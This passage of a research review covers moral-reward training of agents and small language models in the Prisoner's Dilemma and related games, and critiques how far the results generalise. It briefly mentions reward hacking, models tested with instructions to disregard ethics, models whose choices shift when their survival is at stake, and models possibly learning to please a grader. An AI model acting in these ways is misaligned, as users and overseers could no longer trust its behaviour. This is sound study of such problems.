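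Fifteen previous moves can combine in 32,768 ways, so neural networks replace the table of Q-values. Each agent has two networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing, and both learn from the same reward. The payoffs are also harsher than in 2023, with a lone cooperator getting 0 instead of 1 and mutual defectors getting 1 each instead of 2.

The study drops the Virtue-mixed agent and adds four antisocial types by reversing the remaining moral rewards:

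- Anti-Utilitarian agents try to minimise the total payoff.
- Malicious Deontological agents earn a bonus for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.
- Virtue-inequality agents prefer unequal payoffs.
- Virtue-aggression agents earn a bonus for every defection.

Including the Selfish agent, there are nine types of agent. Tennant and colleagues built nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one of every other type, and ran each population 20 times.

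Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, when Utilitarian or kindness agents were in the majority. It was about 60% with a Deontological majority and lower still with an equality majority. It was lowest with an anti-Utilitarian majority, where most games ended in mutual defection.

Much of this reflects who was in the population. In a kindness-majority population, ten of the 16 agents (eight kind, one Utilitarian and one Deontological) have learned to cooperate almost all the time. A Deontological majority also has ten such agents but still falls short by about ten percentage points because of which partners the agents choose.

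### Agents that seek out their exploiters

In the population with a Deontological majority, the Deontological agents mostly chose anti-Utilitarian and aggressive partners, who then defected against them. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which penalizes an agent only for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. The safest partner is therefore one who never cooperates.

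A Deontological agent that never defected would incur no penalty with a cooperator or a habitual defector. But these agents keep making 5% of their game moves at random, and half of those are defections. With a penalty of 5, a Deontological agent therefore incurs an average penalty of 0.125 per game with a cooperative partner and none with a habitual defector. Its calculations don't include the loss of up to 3 points in game reward. So a tiny risk of breaking the rule seems to be enough to make the agent choose the worst partners available.

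Aggressive and malicious agents earned their highest moral rewards in this population by exploiting the Deontological agents, and nothing in the game discouraged them. Prosocial agents generally earned less game reward than selfish or antisocial ones, and the Deontological type earned the least. Tennant and colleagues conclude that a narrowly defined norm can lead agents to sabotage themselves and can reward antisocial behaviour, even though the agents who follow it cooperate nearly 100% of the time.

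### What moved selfish agents

Partner choice can make selfish agents cooperate without any moral reward. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi showed this in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), where a population of selfish learners started by defecting but eventually cooperated. Cooperation depended on some agents learning a strategy like Tit for Tat, which kept defectors from profiting.

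Selfish agents kept defecting in most of the 2024 populations. Where they formed the majority, most other types chose them about as often as anyone else, so a bad record barely reduced the number of games they played. A Utilitarian majority made the selfish agent somewhat more cooperative at first, but the agent's cooperation rate fell to 10% in the second half of training. Only the equality majority had a lasting effect, raising the rate to nearly 40%.

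Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents themselves cooperating about 40% of the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because a selfish agent earns one more point on any given step by defecting, whatever its partner does, so cooperating must earn it more on later steps. Equality agents do best by matching their partners, so they may respond to a partner's last move roughly as Tit for Tat would, while Utilitarian and kindness agents cooperate regardless and give a selfish agent no reason to stop defecting. The evidence is also limited, because it comes from one selfish agent per population, averaged over 20 runs.

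If the explanation is right, the moral types that cooperate most are the worst at getting others to cooperate. A designer who wants an agent to do both would probably need a norm that allows some retaliation, but none of the prosocial formulas rewards retaliation itself.

### Why measure what the reward leaves out

The manifesto argues that researchers should measure outcomes and behaviour that an agent's reward doesn't cover, partly to catch reward hacking. An agent built to maximise one good thing may harm another, and its reward won't reflect the harm.

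The agents in the Deontological majority, for example, did well on moral reward, especially with each other, and on how often they cooperated. The problem is visible only in the game payoffs, where one player in a pair often gets 4 and the other 0, and in the record of who chose whom.

The extra measures also need careful reading, and no single measure would have ranked the populations sensibly. Equality was fairly high in the anti-Utilitarian and aggressive populations, because agents who all defect are equally badly off. In the equality-majority population, mutual defection contributed as much to the equality score as mutual cooperation did. The lowest payoff is a useful check on equality, as it was about 1.5 per game in the Utilitarian and kindness populations and between 0.5 and 1 in most others.

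### How much small games can show

These games are better at showing that a formula is bad than that it is good. If a rule leads agents to their exploiters when there are only two actions and every move is visible, designers have good reason to worry about similar rules in richer settings. Success is harder to interpret because an agent with four states and two actions has only 16 fixed strategies, and four different moral theories led to the same behaviour in the 2023 study. Someone watching those agents couldn't tell a Utilitarian agent from a kind one, or whether either understood a moral principle.

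The games also remove much of what makes moral decisions difficult. The agents don't have to work out which action is cooperative, whom it will affect or how badly. Because the agents in both studies receive their moral reward until the end of training, the results don't show whether the behaviour would continue without that reward.

With a one-step memory, an agent can punish the last defection but can't distinguish a single lapse from a long history of exploitation. The 2024 agents have even less information than the 2023 ones, since they observe a partner's last move but not what provoked it. They therefore can't tell a partner that defected in self-defence from one that cheated a cooperator.

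The choice of game also affects the results. The same selfish agent exploited the four cooperative agents in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma but in fewer than half the runs of the Stag Hunt. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports a similar problem with language models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fairly stable morality scores in a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared benefit, but less stable ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern.

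Even the selfish baseline is less general than the paired experiments suggest. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), purely selfish agents in a population could avoid settling into constant defection if they learned at different rates. Randomness in learning had a similar effect. Tennant and colleagues gave every agent the same learning rate. Their results therefore show that moral rewards can produce cooperation where these particular selfish learners fail, but not that cooperation requires moral rewards.

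The population of sixteen agents is also small. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil lists large and diverse populations among the fundamental challenges still open in research on cooperation between learning agents. In his doctoral project, third-party observers assign reputations according to social norms. A reputation could in principle record whether a defection was justified, information the 2024 agents lacked when they chose their partners.

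## Experiments with language models

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about cooperation before it is trained on a game, so a moral reward might affect more than its moves in that game. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used two of their formulas, the Deontological and the Utilitarian, to train a model playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD). They then checked whether the training carried over to other games. They presented the study at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

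### The prompt and the rewards

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device. At each step it received a prompt with a table of payoffs and both players' last moves. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

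Tennant and colleagues left the words "Prisoner's Dilemma", "cooperate" and "defect" out of the prompt because the model might otherwise have reproduced something about the game from its training data. They called the two moves "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect), and told the model to reply with one of these names and no explanation.

They trained separate copies of the model on four rewards:

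- Game: the model's own points
- Deontological: −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated on the previous step, otherwise 0
- Utilitarian: both players' points added together
- Game + Deontological: the model's own points, minus 3 for breaking the norm

The model lost 6 points for any other answer. Tennant and colleagues could have blocked invalid answers, but they worried that a restricted model might hide undesirable behaviour.

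The opponent was either Tit for Tat or a second language model learning at the same time. Each training run had 1,000 episodes, with five moves per episode against Tit for Tat or three against another model. The researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They left out runs in which the model never produced a valid answer, about one in six of the early attempts.

### How PPO changes the model

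After each episode, the researchers updated the model with PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization. PPO first calculates the advantage A of each answer, which is how much more reward it earned than expected. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Let ρ be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. PPO adjusts the model to maximise the average of

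min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose the model chose "action1" with probability 0.5 and did better than expected. PPO's objective increases as that probability rises to 0.6, but raising it further in the same update adds nothing, so a lucky answer can't change the model too much. A separate penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model, which helps the model keep writing coherent text.

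### What the models learned

With the game reward, the model learned to defect. Tennant and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium against Tit for Tat, but constant defection isn't the best long-run reply. A player who always cooperates with Tit for Tat gets 3 points per step, while one who always defects gets 4 at most once and 1 on every other step. The training probably credited each answer only with the points from that step, and on any single step defecting earns one more point. If so, the models learned to respond to one prompt rather than to play a repeated game.

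The model trained with the Deontological reward soon almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators. During training it tended to cooperate with defectors, although its reward was 0 whatever it did to them. In later tests it mostly defected against them, which suggests that its behaviour towards them was largely accidental.

The Utilitarian model learned to cooperate with Tit for Tat, which its reward favours because cooperating adds 2 to the joint total whatever the opponent does. When two language models trained together, the Utilitarian models defected slightly more often.

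The combined reward produced a model that cooperated and defected about equally often across the five runs but avoided defecting against cooperators. The combination gives an agent a reason to retaliate, which neither the Deontological nor the Utilitarian formula does on its own. Defecting always gains 1 point, but it also loses 3 if the opponent has just cooperated. An agent that considers one step at a time should therefore copy its opponent's last move, as Tit for Tat does.

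### Undoing a selfish strategy

Developers may also need to correct a model that has already learned to behave badly. To test whether a moral reward can do this, Tennant and colleagues trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning that the model changes its priorities, not that it loses knowledge.

The switch raised cooperation, but not to the level of models trained with moral rewards throughout, perhaps because the moral phase was only half as long. The paper is less clear about how these models behaved afterwards. Tennant and colleagues write in one place that the models played similarly to the purely moral ones in tests, but elsewhere they report higher moral regret for every model trained with any reward other than the purely moral ones. On an unrelated prompt that mentioned an opponent's last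 move, the models that switched to the Deontological reward still returned defection more often than chance.

### Four unfamiliar games

Moral regret is the highest moral reward an agent could have obtained in a game minus the reward it obtained. The best possible Deontological reward is 0, for example, so an agent that breaks the norm twice has a regret of 6. Tennant and colleagues used this measure to test the models on the IPD and four other games against an opponent that moved at random. The actions had new names in these tests, "action3" (cooperate) and "action4" (defect).

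The table gives the two players' combined points for each outcome. The last column shows what an agent would get by always cooperating against a random opponent, as a share of the highest total in that game.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 83% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 69% |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
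| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 13% |

In Defective Coordination, a Utilitarian should aim for mutual defection, which gives a total payoff of 8 instead of 2. But the Utilitarian model cooperated in essentially every situation in all five games, including this one. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it had learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperation was always best in the game it trained on.

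The other results provide little evidence against that explanation. Against a random opponent, cooperating gives the highest expected total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, and makes no difference in Bach or Stravinsky. Defective Coordination is therefore the only one of the five games that can distinguish an agent that cares about total welfare from one that always cooperates. The models also did better in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in the three coordination games, matching the pattern in the last column.

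The Deontological model had very little regret by its own standard in all five games. But the Utilitarian model did equally well by that standard, because an agent that never defects can't break the norm. The norm also makes little moral sense in Defective Coordination, where "defect" is only a label for the action that could benefit both players most.

### Names, positions and payoffs

The paper's appendices contain stronger evidence against broad generalisation. In one test, Tennant and colleagues kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperate. The selfish model kept choosing "action2" and so appeared very moral, while the morally trained models appeared worse. The models had learned to favour a particular name and kept favouring it when its payoffs changed.

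The new names in the main tests only partly avoid this problem. "Action3" still had the lower number and came first in the payoff table, as "action1" had in training. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that a model might simply have learned to pick the lower-numbered action.

They also rearranged the payoff table without changing the game. Swapping only the rows or only the columns had little effect. Swapping both made the selfish models cooperate as often as they had previously defected, and score better on moral regret than the Deontological and Utilitarian models. An agent that worked out its choice from the payoffs would have played the same way in every version.

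The models handled a prompt that described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, but they did less well when the prompt gave no numbers. In one such prompt, the model had to choose between cleaning a shared flat and waiting for a flatmate to do it. Another named the Prisoner's Dilemma and included an instruction to assume the usual payoffs. In both cases the choices moved closer to random, although the morally trained models still tended to cooperate and the selfish one to defect.

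Tennant and colleagues also tested whether telling an untrained model to follow a moral value would work as well as training it. The untrained model rarely gave a valid answer, with or without the moral instruction, so the study doesn't show that training is better than a good prompt, only that it changed the model's behaviour. A larger model that could follow the answer format would have made a fairer test.

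The prompt's wording also complicates the result. It asked which action the model would take "to achieve the highest possible score in points", even when the model was rewarded for something else. This arguably makes the result more impressive, because the model learned to act morally despite being asked to maximise its score. But the researchers were also rewarding it for disregarding part of a question. Someone who sincerely asks a model which move scores highest wants a correct answer, and the study does not show that the trained models could distinguish being asked for advice from being asked to act.

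An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, also question the claim of generalisation, arguing that the long training and the similarity between the training and test scenarios make it difficult to establish. Tennant and her co-authors seem to accept that more variety is needed. In the workshop version of their study, *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, they name training across many diverse environments as the next step.

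### Larger models

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) applied a similar method to three larger models: Gemma 2 with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The largest already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before any training. A penalty for defection can correct almost nothing in an agent that hardly ever defects, and in one experiment the moral reward applied to fewer than 0.5% of answers.

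The training still seems to have changed the model. On 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 78% to 66.5%. Training on the game reward alone left it at 77.5%, and the two smaller models showed no such drop. The 27-billion-parameter model still gave clear yes-or-no answers, so formatting problems don't explain its lower accuracy.

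Singh also gave the models instructions designed to make them disregard ethics, and scored their choices in short stories from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. These instructions raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score by 0.162 on average without moral training, but by only 0.032 with it. The training therefore made the model less susceptible to such instructions, but it also made the model's ordinary moral judgements less accurate.

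It's hard to explain either effect as the model learning the conditional cooperation norm, because the model had so few chances to break that norm. In Singh's control, random rewards gave no protection against the instructions. But the model received the random reward after every answer and the moral reward only rarely, so Singh acknowledges that some other property of a rare reward might explain part of the benefit.

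### Which games transfer

If a capable model already cooperates in the IPD, a designer needs a game the model can still learn from. *Pedagogical Games*, a paper on the website of the ICML machine-learning conference, tests several kinds of game. Like the ICLR study, it uses explicit moral rewards in numerical games with no moral language. Training reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with content unrelated to the games.

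This is much better evidence of generalisation than a change of payoff table, but the benefit appeared after training on iterated public goods games and not on pairwise reciprocity games. It also depended on the game's complexity suiting the model's ability. The 35% figure is the largest reduction rather than a typical one.

The IPD is the best-known pairwise reciprocity game, so the result supports Tennant and colleagues' general method but casts doubt on their choice of game. One possible reason for the result is that an agent can do well in a two-player game by reacting to its opponent's last move. In a public goods game, it has to account for how its choice affects a group, which may be closer to what avoiding harm requires elsewhere.

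Training on games can also make agents perform worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), agents went through a series of progressively more complex games and were then tested on a public goods game in which players could punish one another. Their payoffs fell by 27.4%. In a four-player Stag Hunt, by contrast, letting agents send a one-word message before they moved raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. Payoffs don't measure morality, and this curriculum didn't use moral rewards, but the study suggests that more training on games isn't automatically better and that letting agents communicate may sometimes be a simpler solution.

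Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Align Once* that one aligned agent in a team version of the IPD could spread cooperative behaviour to untrained agents through conversation alone. The language models in the ICLR study couldn't have done this because they could only name an action.

### Training on reasons and on worked answers

Moral rewards for actions do not depend on why a model chose them. An and Du reward the reasoning as well. They start from 680 morally ambiguous scenarios that people had annotated, and add examples of how a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would reason about each. On scenarios outside the training set, scores for following the intended framework rose by 0.757 for utilitarian reasoning and 0.450 for deontological reasoning.

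These scenarios are closer to ordinary moral problems than a payoff table is. However, a model can learn to produce the right sort of argument without acting on it. Singh tested a similar idea by having another language model grade the moral reasoning, and found that in the largest model this worked about as well as rewarding actions. Singh also warns that the trained model may have learned whatever style the grader scored highly.

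Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, do without trial and error. They write down a utility function, calculate the best strategies under it, and train a model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. One of their functions describes *homo economicus*, who cares only about their own payoff. The other describes *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Economists commonly write the second as

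U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the moral question. With the payoffs in the ICLR study, an agent cooperates once κ exceeds one third, whatever its opponent does. The idea resembles the generalisation test that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker apply to theft, although here it is a matter of degree and a large enough payoff can outweigh it.

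This approach is closer to the top-down end of the continuum than moral rewards are, because someone has to work out the right answers before training begins. That is easy in a small game but probably impossible in most real situations. With a moral reward, the designer only needs a way to score what the agent does.

### When ethics and payoffs conflict

Lu and colleagues were motivated partly by language models' tendency to cooperate too much. In their tests of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o cooperated excessively and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, came closer to maximising its payoff. Together with Singh's finding about the larger Gemma model, these results might suggest that recent models hardly need moral rewards.

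*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* tests language models in MoralSim, a simulation that puts the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game into realistic settings where the most profitable action is unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. The share of morally aligned choices ranged from 7.9% to 76.3% across models, and more capable models weren't generally more ethical. Models' choices also depended on whether an agent's survival was at stake.

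A model that cooperates in an abstract game may still act badly when it could gain from doing so. MoralSim would be a harder test for morally trained models than another abstract payoff game, because a model can't pass it by choosing the action with the lower number.

### Adding what users want

An explicit moral reward would give every user the same morality, even if it transferred well. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) accept that such rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different people. They propose combining explicit rewards with reward models learned from people's preferences, as in RLHF. The explicit reward would be a foundation that anyone can inspect, and the learned one would adjust the model to a particular user's moral views.

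The paper argues for this position without testing it. The difficulty is deciding what to do when the two rewards conflict. If a developer adds them together, a strong enough preference could outweigh the moral foundation. If the moral reward always takes priority, the user's preferences matter only where the foundation leaves a choice open, and the developer has to decide how much to leave open.
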